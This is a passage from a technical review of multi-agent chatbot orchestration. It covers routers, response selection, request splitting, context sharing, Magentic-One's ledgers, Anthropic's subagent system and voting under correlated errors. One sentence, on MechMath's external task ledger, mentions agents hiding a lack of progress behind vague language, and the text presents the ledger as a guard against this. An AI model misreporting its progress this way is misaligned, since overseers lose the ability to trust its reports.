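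The ceiling is partly unfair to routers, because the oracle chooses based on which answers are correct, while a router has only the question. Suppose two models each get a certain kind of question right half the time, independently and at random. At least one will be right 75% of the time, but no router can score above 50%, since nothing in the question shows which model will succeed. Shihab and colleagues prove more generally that the best possible router using only the question can do no better than the oracle and may do no better than the best single model.

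Luck doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, though. When Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from each of nine models and took the majority result, the ceiling fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The models did have different strengths, but the routers failed to predict them.

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. This works for questions that most models can answer but fails for those that only a few can. These hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Training eight routers more thoroughly, with larger encoders and about 13 times as many questions, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. With the same extra data, kNN did as well as the average of the eight.

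Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *LLMRouterBench*, which tested routers on 20 small models. On questions that at most three of the models could answer, two of the leading routers picked one of those models less than 25% of the time.

Routers look more useful when cost matters. In a second test, Li and colleagues used 13 large models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others failed to match GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, but it chose from its own set of models, so the models may explain its poor score as much as the routing does. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets up a public leaderboard for comparing routers, but its results need the same caution because each router chooses from its own models.

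These results are less discouraging for an orchestrator whose agents are specialists. Li and colleagues found that the top routers did about as well as a rule that picks the best model for each dataset, which suggests that the routers mostly identify the subject of a question. That is most of what a router needs to do when choosing between an airline's bot and an insurer's bot, and neither bot could handle both subjects alone. The results apply more directly to a company with several general assistants that all have access to the same data. Such a company might do just as well by sending every question to its best assistant, unless it wants to save money.

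Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router part of each model's attempt before it chooses a model. An orchestrator could instead wait for the complete answers. Clarke and colleagues compared this approach with routing across their 19 assistants.

### Overlapping agents and requests that no agent can handle

Many requests in AgentSearchBench had several suitable agents. This is a problem for a classifier that learns one correct agent per question, as Zolitschka's did. If the Quora bot and the Wikipedia bot can both answer how far away the moon is, the label depends only on which dataset the question came from, and the classifier has to learn a distinction that doesn't matter to the user. Shihab and colleagues avoid this by estimating each model's probability of success separately. If two models both score 0.9, the router can choose the cheaper one.

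Overlap also makes routers hard to grade. *SSR* (2026) introduces a test set of 1,000 artificial agent cards, including 150 "capability twins" designed to overlap with others. Each of its 250 requests has a set of requirements that only one card fully meets. This makes scoring simple, but in a real directory, several agents might do the job equally well.

Requests that no agent can handle get less attention. Every question in Zolitschka's test belonged to one of the six bots, and Wu and colleagues discarded requests on which all the agents they tried had failed. When Wu and colleagues used realistic requests from other benchmarks, for which there might be no suitable agent, the search methods scored noticeably lower. In Shihab and colleagues' study, 14% of the school mathematics problems could not be solved by any of the eight models.

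A router that always picks the highest-scoring agent will forward a request even when no agent can handle it. If the traveller asks her airline-and-insurance assistant about a visa, the airline's bot might score 0.2 and the insurer's bot 0.1, so the airline's bot would get a question it can't answer. With a minimum score, the orchestrator could decline or ask her for more detail instead. This requires a separate estimate for each agent. If the scores must add up to 100%, as in many classifiers, one bot can score highly just because the other is even less suitable. The developer also has to choose the minimum score using requests that should be rejected, and the agents' own sample questions include none.

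## Splitting a request and carrying the conversation across agents

A router works best on a request that contains a single question. The traveller's request contains two, and she might well add a third about later flights that day. Before the orchestrator chooses agents, it has to separate these questions and identify which depend on the answers to others.

### Finding the dependencies

Zolitschka's broker split requests at the question marks. This fails for "does my insurance pay if I miss it?", because the insurer's bot can't tell what "it" is. A language model can instead write out each part as a complete question and name the agent that should answer it:

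- A (airline's bot): How long is the connection on this booking?
- B (insurer's bot): Does this policy pay if the customer misses a connection of that length?
- C (airline's bot): Which later flights go to the same destination that day?

Question B depends on the answer to question A, while A and C don't depend on any other answers. In a graph with a point for each question and an arrow for each dependency, the only arrow goes from A to B.

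The orchestrator can immediately send every question that doesn't depend on another question's answer. When a reply arrives, the orchestrator inserts the result into each question that needs it, and sends that question once nothing is missing. The dependencies must never form a loop, because the orchestrator could never send two questions that each need the other's answer.

Suppose the airline's bot takes three seconds to answer and the insurer's bot takes four. Asking everything at once takes four seconds, while asking one bot after the other, as the arrow requires, takes seven. C adds no time in either case because it runs alongside A.

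If the orchestrator asks the bots in parallel, the insurer's bot doesn't have the connection time, so it can only say that the policy pays if the airline scheduled at least 90 minutes. If the orchestrator shortens this to "yes, your policy covers missed connections", the traveller gets a wrong answer even though both bots answered correctly.

The orchestrator asks the insurer's bot second, with a rewritten question: "The scheduled connection is 50 minutes. Does the policy pay if the customer misses the second flight?" The bot answers no. Asking in sequence takes three seconds longer but produces a definite answer. It also lets an early mistake spread. If the airline's bot had misread the booking as 95 minutes, the insurer's bot would have said yes. Asking for the rule along with the verdict is safer, because the orchestrator can then check one against the other.

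Some dependencies appear only after work has started. *MadAgents* (Plehn, Schiller and Schmal, 2026) describes an orchestrator for particle physics software. When a user asked it to install a simulator and two companion programs, it wrote a seven-step plan that included a step for ROOT, a large package that one of the companions needs. The user had mentioned ROOT in the request. Plehn and colleagues say that without this hint, the plan would most likely have left ROOT out, and the agents would have discovered the problem when the companion failed to install. The orchestrator therefore has a helper that revises the plan as steps finish and a reviewer that checks the results.

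### How much of the conversation to pass on

Each specialist also needs some context. The orchestrator can send it the full conversation history, a summary, a few named variables or only its own question. The processing this requires is usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| What the insurer's bot receives | Tokens | Privacy | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
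| The full history | Most, and more with every turn | The insurer sees everything she told the airline | Nothing, though the bot may overlook a fact in a long chat |
| A summary | Few to read, but writing it takes another model call | Depends on the summary | Anything that seemed unimportant to the summariser |
| Named variables, such as "connection = 50 minutes" | Very few | The insurer sees only the chosen fields | Anything that has no field |
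| Only the sub-request | Fewest | The insurer sees least | Earlier results, unless the orchestrator writes them into the question |

Token use grows in proportion to the number of agents. Sending a 6,000-token history to five specialists uses 30,000 tokens before any of them starts work, while sending each one a 100-token question uses 500.

But short messages can omit important details. Suppose the traveller mentioned early in the chat that her connection was 100 minutes until the airline moved her first flight. That could matter a great deal to an insurer, but the message "connection = 50 minutes" omits it. The orchestrator may not identify this detail as important, because only the insurer's bot has the policy.

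Isolation also keeps the specialists' material from filling the main conversation. BestHub's *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems* describes a support agent that looks up a faulty order and adds over 2,000 tokens of order history to its context before it addresses the fault. A separate lookup agent could return only the core details. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the AI company's advice, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

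In MadAgents, the specialists see only the orchestrator's instructions and their own earlier work. When an agent's history gets long, a summariser condenses the oldest part. This design is reasonable when one team wrote all the agents and can inspect a specialist's work. With another company's black-box agent, the orchestrator can't check what was left out of a reply, and the user can't take back what the orchestrator has passed on.

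### Who keeps the conversation

Runkle uses three scenarios to compare keeping a supervisor agent in control of the chat with handing the chat off to a specialist agent. Runkle wrote the comparison for LangChain, which makes software for building agents.

When a user asks an assistant to buy coffee, the supervisor design takes four model calls and the handoff design takes three, because the supervisor has to process the specialist's result before replying. If the user then asks for another coffee, the supervisor design needs four more calls, while the handoff design needs only two because the coffee agent is still active and has the earlier exchange in its context.

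The result is different for a question that compares three programming languages, each with its own specialist. A supervisor can query all three specialists at once, using five calls and about 9,000 tokens. Handoffs have to happen one after another, which takes at least seven calls and about 14,000 tokens. These figures are LangChain's own illustrations and would change with the design of the agents.

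A handoff could also answer the traveller's question. The airline's bot would report the 50 minutes and pass the chat to the insurer's bot, which would apply its rule to that number. However, the airline's bot would have to recognise that an insurance question remained and have a way to reach the insurer. Under a supervisor, only the orchestrator needs a list of the other agents.

The choice also affects follow-up questions. If the traveller next asks "what about a hotel?", a supervisor can use the history to write a complete question, such as "Does this policy pay for a hotel after a missed 50-minute connection?" It then chooses an agent as it would for a new request. The specialists in Runkle's supervisor design don't remember earlier requests, so the supervisor must send the policy number again.

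After a handoff, the follow-up goes to whichever agent is handling the chat. This works for the hotel question if the insurer's bot answered last. If the traveller asks about later flights instead, the insurer's bot has to detect the change of subject and pass her back.

*Different but Equal* (Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues, 2018) describes more detailed rules in finch, a Brazilian system with one general investment adviser bot and three product expert bots in a shared chat. An expert answers when the user addresses it by name or asks about its product. Otherwise, the last bot to speak answers the next message, except that the general adviser always handles requests to simulate returns. IBM's orchestrator also has a rule for staying with the current agent. Such rules help with a follow-up like "and the risks?", where the words alone don't identify the right expert.

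### Magentic-One's two ledgers

For a long task, an orchestrator also needs a record of the requests it has sent and the information it has gathered. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft research system that keeps two such records. Its orchestrator directs four specialists: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

The first record is the task ledger. Before making a plan, the orchestrator lists the facts it was given, the facts to look up, the facts to work out and its educated guesses. For the traveller, the booking number would be given, the connection time and the policy's conditions would have to be looked up, and whether the policy pays would have to be worked out. A guess might be that travel policies usually set a minimum connection time. Because guesses are listed separately, agents that get stuck can use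 them without mistaking them for established facts.

The orchestrator then reads the specialists' descriptions and writes a step-by-step plan in ordinary language. It uses the plan as a guide but can depart from it.

The second record is the progress ledger, which the orchestrator fills in before each step by answering five questions:

1. Is the request complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
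4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. When the counter goes above two, it stops, considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. All the agents then clear their contexts. This stops a failed attempt from influencing the next one, but the agents lose anything that isn't in the ledger. According to *AgentX* (2025), which ran Magentic-One alongside other designs, each agent receives the fact sheet and the plan, and passes on its reflections on what its tools returned rather than its whole context.

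Magentic-One, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, completed 38% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that involve web searches, files and calculation. People scored 92%. These results are dated, but one experiment is still informative. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with one that only chose the next speaker, performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. The replacement had no ledgers, but it also made no plans, gave no explicit instructions and couldn't detect loops, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing ledgers.

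Magentic-One compared better with its competitors on hard tasks than on easy ones. Fourney and colleagues suspect that its extra machinery helps with long tasks but creates more chances for error on short ones.

Later systems have kept the ledgers but changed who controls them. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator agrees on a plan with the user before starting and needs the user's approval to replace it. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps its task ledger outside the conversation. Each entry has an identifier, a task, an owner and a status, and software checks that every pending task has an owner. This makes it harder for an agent to hide a lack of progress behind vague language.

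### Anthropic's lead agent and subagents

Magentic-One's orchestrator calls its specialists one at a time, while Anthropic's Research feature, from 2025, runs subagents in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that a lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off its context after 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, each with its own context, to search different aspects of the question. When they return their findings, the lead agent either creates more subagents or finishes. Once it finishes, a separate agent adds the citations.

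Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's advice that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early versions of its system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query, or had agents distracting each other with updates. The lead agent now starts three to five subagents at once, and each uses several tools at once. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

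On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This task suits parallel work because an agent can look up one company's board without waiting for another's.

The system also used far more tokens. Anthropic says its agents typically use about four times as many as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. In a separate browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using more tokens.

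Anthropic called the design a poor fit for tasks where the agents all need the same context or depend heavily on each other. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was more sceptical. *Cognition / Devin* reports Yan's view that several agents working together were fragile in 2025 because decisions were too dispersed and the agents couldn't share context thoroughly enough. The two companies disagreed less than this suggests. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that Anthropic's post repeatedly deals with the same problem of context, and Anthropic had chosen research tasks where subagents need to share little context.

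Anthropic has since become more cautious. In January 2026, it said multi-agent systems use three to ten times the usual number of tokens, according to *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026). *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77* (panicdev, 2026) quotes a passage about teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. In October 2026, Anthropic published advice on when to fold subagents back into the main agent. The company said using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as they become relevant, can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

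### A procedure that worked better in one prompt

Splitting can also do harm when one model could have handled the whole task. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) tested this on customer-service conversations that follow a fixed procedure, using flowcharts for travel booking (14 steps), Zoom technical support (14 steps) and insurance claims (55 steps).

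Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the service agent in every conversation, and Claude also played the customers. In the orchestrated version, a program built with LangGraph tracked the current step and gave the model that step's instructions. Wherever the flowchart branched, an extra model call chose the branch. In the other version, the model had the whole flowchart in its prompt and worked through it on its own.

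Each version handled 200 conversations per procedure. Claude graded all 1,200 from 1 to 5 for task success, accuracy, consistency, handling of difficulties and naturalness, without being told which version it was reading. The version with the whole procedure in the prompt averaged between 4.53 and 5.00 on these measures. The orchestrated version averaged between 4.17 and 4.84, and scored lower on every measure in every domain. A conversation counted as a failure if it scored 3 or less for task success.

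| Procedure | Failures with one prompt | Failures when orchestrated | Cost with one prompt | Cost when orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% | $0.103 | $0.077 |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% | $0.076 | $0.054 |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% | $0.223 | $0.174 |

The single prompt cost more per conversation, even though it needed fewer model calls, because every call included the full procedure.

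In travel booking, the orchestrated agent often ended the conversation too early or went back and forth between collecting details and assessing them. In insurance claims, it took wrong branches, which made it skip phases or loop indefinitely. When it misclassified a claim at the start, it asked the wrong questions and reached the wrong coverage decision.

One of the paper's examples is less convincing. Dennis and colleagues blame the orchestrator for treating a budget of €2,600 as the total for four friends, when the simulated customer meant €2,600 each. But in the printed excerpt, the customer also calls it a total before correcting the agent.

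Claude's grades might be biased towards the freer writing that a single prompt allows, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade all the conversations again. Its grades were significantly higher for the single prompt in 11 of the 15 comparisons and for orchestration in none, though the difference in naturalness almost disappeared.

The experiment covers one model, one orchestration framework and simulated customers. The longest procedure was only about 4,000 tokens, so it fitted easily into a prompt. More importantly for an orchestrator of several chatbots, neither version consulted any specialists or outside data. The result is a good reason for a company not to split its own procedure needlessly, but it doesn't apply to the traveller's question, which needs two companies' records. Dennis and colleagues accept that orchestration may still help with external systems, combinations of different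 models, open-ended tasks and weaker models.

### One visible bot or several?

A few small studies have tested whether users do better when they can see the specialists. In *Single or multiple conversational agents?*, Chaves and Gerosa (2018) ran a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which people secretly play the part of the software. Participants asked about visiting a destination. Their conversations had much the same structure with one bot as with several, but with several they reported more confusion and found ways to organise turn-taking.

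Pinhanez and colleagues made the cleanest comparison between a single bot and a group. They created a single-bot version of finch by putting all four bots' messages under one name, so both versions had the same knowledge and wording. Of 69 people who completed an online test, 33 used the single bot and 36 used the group. Users of the two versions did not differ significantly in which investment they chose or how much they trusted the system.

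They did ask different questions. On average, 47% of the messages in the group version were about the three products finch covered, compared with 36% in the single-bot version. Pinhanez and colleagues think seeing the named experts helped users predict what the system could answer. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference was barely significant even on a one-sided test. In a second study, 12 of the 16 people who tried both versions in a laboratory said they would recommend the single bot to a friend, often because it was simpler and more direct.

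The 19 participants in *One Agent Too Many* preferred the single bot much more strongly, giving it an average usability score of 86 out of 100, compared with 56 for an interface that made them choose among Alexa, Google Assistant, Houndify and Adasa before each question. But the single bot also gave better answers. It sent each question to all four assistants and returned the reply that best matched, completing 71% of the tasks compared with 57% when users chose. Only one participant knew Houndify and none knew Adasa, so many choices must have been close to guesses. Everyone also seems to have used the single bot first, which could have affected the ratings.

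A newer study supports showing users several bots. In *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System*, Yang, Tian and Zhang (2025) had 12 people discuss problems such as burnout or an injury at work with both a plain GPT-4o chatbot and a group chat of bots playing a safety specialist, a human resources adviser and a fellow worker. The group chat scored 85 for usability and the plain chatbot 72, and 11 of the 12 people preferred the group chat. However, the plain chatbot had neither the personas nor the reference documents, which may explain some or all of the difference. Among the psychological needs measured, the group chat's largest advantage was in how connected people felt, which matters more for emotional support than for checking an insurance policy.

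Several visible bots may also influence users more than one does. In *Is two better than one?* (2018), a group of agents was generally more persuasive than a single agent. This could help encourage healthy habits, but it is less desirable if the airline's bot and the insurer's bot are both selling products.

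## Collecting several answers and choosing one

An orchestrator that uses response selection, unlike a router, chooses from replies that several agents have already given to the same request. These replies are called the candidate pool.

### Priority lists and trained rankers

Chatbot builders used response selection well before large language models. In 2017, Amazon held the first Alexa Prize, a contest in which universities built small-talk bots for Amazon's customers to rate. *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes Alana, one of the three finalists. Alana combined seven bots: a quiz, a collection of facts and jokes, a weather service, a set of answers about Alana's personality, a general-knowledge service, a news search and a small-talk bot.

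Not every bot replied to every message. Alana filtered out profanity and most other unsuitable replies, then chose from the rest in three steps:

1. If the quiz, fact, weather, personality or general-knowledge bot had replied, Alana used that reply. If several of them had, it took the one that comes earliest in this list.
2. Otherwise, it used the news bot's reply if this continued a story already under discussion.
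3. Otherwise, a ranking function scored the remaining replies and Alana used the best one.

If the filter left nothing, the user got a random fun fact.

A fixed order of bots suits something like a weather bot, which replies only when somebody asks about the weather. But Clarke and colleagues object that whoever sets the order must know the bots intimately and keep the order up to date. That is hard with other companies' black-box agents.

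The ranking function was a weighted sum. A reply scored highly if it mentioned the same people or places as the user, and slightly higher if it asked a question. It lost points for repeating Alana's recent replies or for resembling a dull stock reply such as "I don't know".

Papaioannou and colleagues then tried to learn the weights from data. A ranker trained on film dialogue, Twitter and old chat logs only learned to prefer replies that resembled those sources. The researchers retrained it on 60,000 examples from the contest, counting every reply in a conversation rated 4 or 5 as good and every reply in one rated 1 or 2 as bad. These labels are crude because a good conversation can contain bad replies. Customers gave the trained ranker an average of 3.28 over 272 conversations and the hand-made one 3.26 over 191. The difference of 0.02 could easily be chance, though Papaioannou and colleagues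 count it as an improvement.

Other rankers used more of the conversation. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) describes a later, neural version of Alana's ranker, which read each candidate together with recent turns and a label for the bot that wrote each word. Another contestant, MILABot, used reinforcement learning. According to *Conversational AI* (2018), an overview of the contest, this let a ranker weigh satisfying the customer immediately against the longer-term effect of a reply.

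Evorus (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018), which Zolitschka later used as a baseline, left most of the choosing to people. Chatbots and paid crowd workers proposed replies, and the workers voted on them. An upvote counted as 1 and a downvote as −0.5. Evorus sent a reply to the user once the reply's total reached 0.4 times the number of active workers, so with five workers a reply needed a total of 2.

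Evorus also used the votes to choose which chatbots to call. It ranked the bots by multiplying each one's past acceptance rate by the similarity between the new message and messages the bot had handled well. A new bot started with an acceptance rate of 30%, as though workers had accepted about 25 of its first 83 replies. Evorus called the top-ranked bot and one random lower-ranked bot to keep collecting evidence about both.

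Eighty people held 281 conversations with the system. In the first phase, chatbots supplied 12.44% of the replies, and an automatic voter took over some of the workers' upvotes. Each message cost $0.142 on average, compared with $0.211 when people did all the work, and outside raters found the conversations about equally good.

The most successful chatbot in that phase ignored the conversation and picked stock phrases at random, such as "Can you provide some more details?". Workers accepted 41.67% of them. When Huang and colleagues required two human votes instead of one, a bot that reused old answers to similar questions overtook it. A lenient selector seems to favour noncommittal replies, which Alana's penalty for dullness was meant to prevent.

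### Previewing a reply before acting on it

Collecting replies from several agents and discarding most of them is harmless when the agents only make small talk, but it can cause harm when they can book flights or submit forms, because discarding a reply does not undo the action.

Rizk, Isahagian and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversational Digital Assistant for Intelligent Process Automation*, describe an orchestrator from IBM for office tasks such as handling loan applications. It sends each request to every agent. An agent returns a preview of its reply, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a "stickiness" value, which is 1 if the agent is in the middle of an exchange with the user and 0 if it isn't. The orchestrator then works in three steps:

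1. The scorer puts the agents' confidences on a common scale, since different developers may calculate them differently. One simple version takes the larger of an agent's confidence and its stickiness.
2. The selector keeps the agent with the highest score, or the top few, provided that they exceed a minimum. If none does, the request is outside the assistant's scope.
3. The sequencer puts the selected agents in order, because one agent may need another's output.

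Suppose the traveller writes "move me to the later flight and check that I'm still insured". The airline's bot reports a confidence of 0.9, the insurer's bot 0.7 and a hotel bot 0.1. With a minimum confidence of 0.5, the selector keeps the airline's and insurer's bots. The sequencer puts the airline's bot first because the insurer's bot needs the new connection time.

An agent must not take any action while previewing its reply. If the airline's bot rebooked the flight just to show how it would reply, the traveller would have a new flight even if the orchestrator rejected that reply. Similarly, two travel agents' bots could each buy her a ticket. IBM's agents therefore have a preview mode, which only drafts a reply, and an execute mode, which acts. The orchestrator requests execution only from the agents it has selected.

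It is not always obvious which actions need this protection. *A Unified Conversational Assistant Framework for Business Process Automation* (Rizk, Bhandwalder and colleagues, 2020) treats a credit check as changing the world, because repeated checks can count against the applicant, and suggests doing the same for a paid database query. An agent that only chats can use one mode for both purposes.

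An orchestrator can't add a preview mode to someone else's chatbot, or confirm that a black-box agent's preview is harmless. When a request involves an action, it would probably be safer to send it to one agent, or to ask several agents only for information and request the action afterwards.

IBM's simple scoring rule always gives an agent in mid-conversation the maximum score of 1, so that agent may keep being chosen after the user has changed the subject. The confidence values are the agents' own estimates, as is the reliability figure in a WARREN advertisement. IBM's two papers illustrate the design with travel requests and loan applications but don't measure how often it selects the right agent.

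### Choosing among 19 assistants

Clarke and colleagues compared response selection directly with routing. They collected 5,550 requests from crowd workers, 150 in each of 37 domains such as weather, directions and flight information. They put every request to 19 commercial assistants, which produced 105,450 replies. Five workers read the replies to each request, and a reply counted as correct if at least three of the five workers chose it.

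Most of the selectors convert the question and the reply into separate embeddings and measure how similar they are. A reply can therefore score well by staying on topic without answering the question. For example, "Weather information is currently unavailable" closely matches "What is the weather in Santa Clara today?" but doesn't tell the user the weather.

Clarke and colleagues' own selector, MARS, reads the question and reply as one piece of text, so it can compare each word of the reply with each word of the question before producing a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on replies marked correct or incorrect, so it could learn that "currently unavailable" usually signals a failure. MARS has to process every question-and-reply pair from scratch, whereas separate embeddings can be stored and reused, but the extra work is manageable with 19 short replies per question.

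| Method, with 19 assistants | Requests answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Routing by the assistants' descriptions | 43.59% |
| Google Assistant, the best single assistant | 48.06% |
| Selecting the reply that shares most words with the question | 59.94% |
| Routing by example requests | 61.88% |
| Selecting with separate embeddings (best version) | 71.66% |
| Selecting with the joint encoder | 83.55% |

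Routing by description did worse than sending everything to Google Assistant. Routing by example did better, but it had trouble where several assistants covered the same domain. Alexa could answer many weather questions but failed on one about humidity. Alexa and Houndify were both good at questions about age, but only Houndify could work out how old someone born in 1967 would be on a given date in 1995. A router is unlikely to predict such gaps, but a selector can detect them from the failed reply. On travel suggestions, the joint encoder scored 97% and the best router scored 57%.

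The paper gives MARS's lead over the best single assistant as 32%. This figure seems to compare MARS's score in the test with 19 assistants to Google's score in a smaller test with four. MARS's lead in the 19-assistant test is 35.5 points.

All these percentages leave out the requests that no assistant could answer. Of the 1,850 test requests, only 1,186 had a reply that enough workers accepted. MARS picked a correct reply for about 991 of them, or about 54% of all the test requests. Google Assistant alone resolved about 31%. For the other 664, the best response would have been to admit failure, but the test didn't measure that. The workers also judged replies by what they read, so some confident but false replies may have counted as correct.

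An orchestrator that selects also benefits immediately when one of its assistants improves. Clarke and colleagues found that increasing the number of assistants from four to 19 raised MARS's score from 79.7% to 83.55%, while the best router's score fell from 69% to 61.88%.

### What a vote can add

When several agents can answer the same question, the orchestrator can also compare their answers with each other. The simplest way to choose one is to return the most common answer.

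Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses to explain its own voting system. For an odd number M of independent voters, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

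P = Σ C(M, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than M/2, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. If p is above one half, P approaches 1 as M grows. If p is below one half, voting makes things worse. Three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after a split of eight to six. An orchestrator that reports its confidence to the user should therefore base it on how the advisers split in that particular vote.

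More accurate agents should get more weight in a vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if mistakes are independent and there are two possible answers, the best weight for an agent with accuracy x is log(x / (1 − x)). An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the stronger agent should outvote two of the weaker ones. If all the agents are equally accurate, the best rule is a plain majority.

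Voting is harder with chatbot replies than with multiple-choice answers because the orchestrator must first decide which replies mean the same thing. The agents also need access to the same facts. Three travel assistants that can all read the booking could vote on the length of the connection, but voting wouldn't work between the airline's bot and the insurer's bot, which have different information.

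### Why shared errors defeat voting

The 78.4% figure assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. If all three are right or wrong together half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same web page, the majority is right 70% of the time in those cases, like a single agent, and 78.4% of the time in the rest. The average is 74.2%, which is half the improvement over a single agent that independent mistakes would give.

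Even an unlimited number of agents would reach only 85% accuracy, because half the questions are subject to the shared outcome, which is wrong 30% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate falls to the probability that shared circumstances push the voters' accuracy below one half. If shared circumstances lower the voters' accuracy but always leave it above one half, a large enough vote still finds the right answer.

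How much do language models' errors overlap in practice? Researchers often express this as an effective number of voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test.

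Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Asking the same model several times barely helped. Its errors had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote of three samples reduced the average loss by only 0.001. The errors of open models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6. According to Li and Hai's formula, if agents are right 80% of the time and their errors have this correlation, even a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent.

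Three models predicting share prices in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) behaved even more like a single model. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

A vote can also be less accurate than the best single agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

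Choosing better models may not stop the agents from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, as did models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. This is also a problem for judges, the language models that score or rank candidate answers, because they may share the agents' misconceptions.

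Voting helps when agents fail on different questions. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* describes three classifiers that used the same model to identify speakers in council meetings but gave it different inputs. They were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and a majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones the other two didn't make. This suggests that adding an agent with different evidence helps an orchestrator more than adding another with the same evidence.

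If the developer can measure the overlap, the voting rule can account for it. In one experiment, Ai and colleagues estimated weights from how often the models agreed, without using the correct answers. This raised accuracy from 17.23% to 24.79% on a subset of test questions where at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong option.

Li and Hai varied the number of votes needed for approval. For instance, an orchestrator might require four of five agents to agree before it tells the traveller that her insurance will pay, because a false yes could cost her more than a false no. In their tests, setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also allowing for correlated errors increased the reduction to about 16%.

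### How often a correct answer loses

The Colombian result shows that a correct answer can be among the candidates and still lose the vote. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, studied how often this happens and whether a judge can prevent it.

One study began with 2,450 multiple-choice medical questions, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered three times under each of four arrangements. In the first, a single agent gave one answer. In the second, five agents answered separately and voted. In the third, an "open committee", five agents answered, read each other's work and revised their answers, and a judge then chose one. In the fourth, an "evidence board", a judge received the five agents' evidence without their names or the number of agents who had chosen each answer.

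| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens used, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 39.88% | 1.00 |
| Vote of five | 41.06% | 4.96 |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 |

The committee used more than twice as many tokens as the vote and gained 1.14 points. The evidence board's advantage over the vote was small enough to be due to chance.

The three multi-agent arrangements scored 13 to 14 points below the oracle ceiling for the agents' initial answers. When the most common initial answer was wrong but another agent had the right one, the committee still returned that wrong answer 73% of the time, and the evidence board 60% of the time. As with routers, luck must account for some of the gap.

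Ji and colleagues then kept the candidate answers fixed to study selection alone. They built 81,390 pools of eight answers each from 16,278 questions in five benchmarks, including the medical one. Each answer came with a written justification. A judge received the eight justifications in shuffled order, without their final answers, and ranked them.

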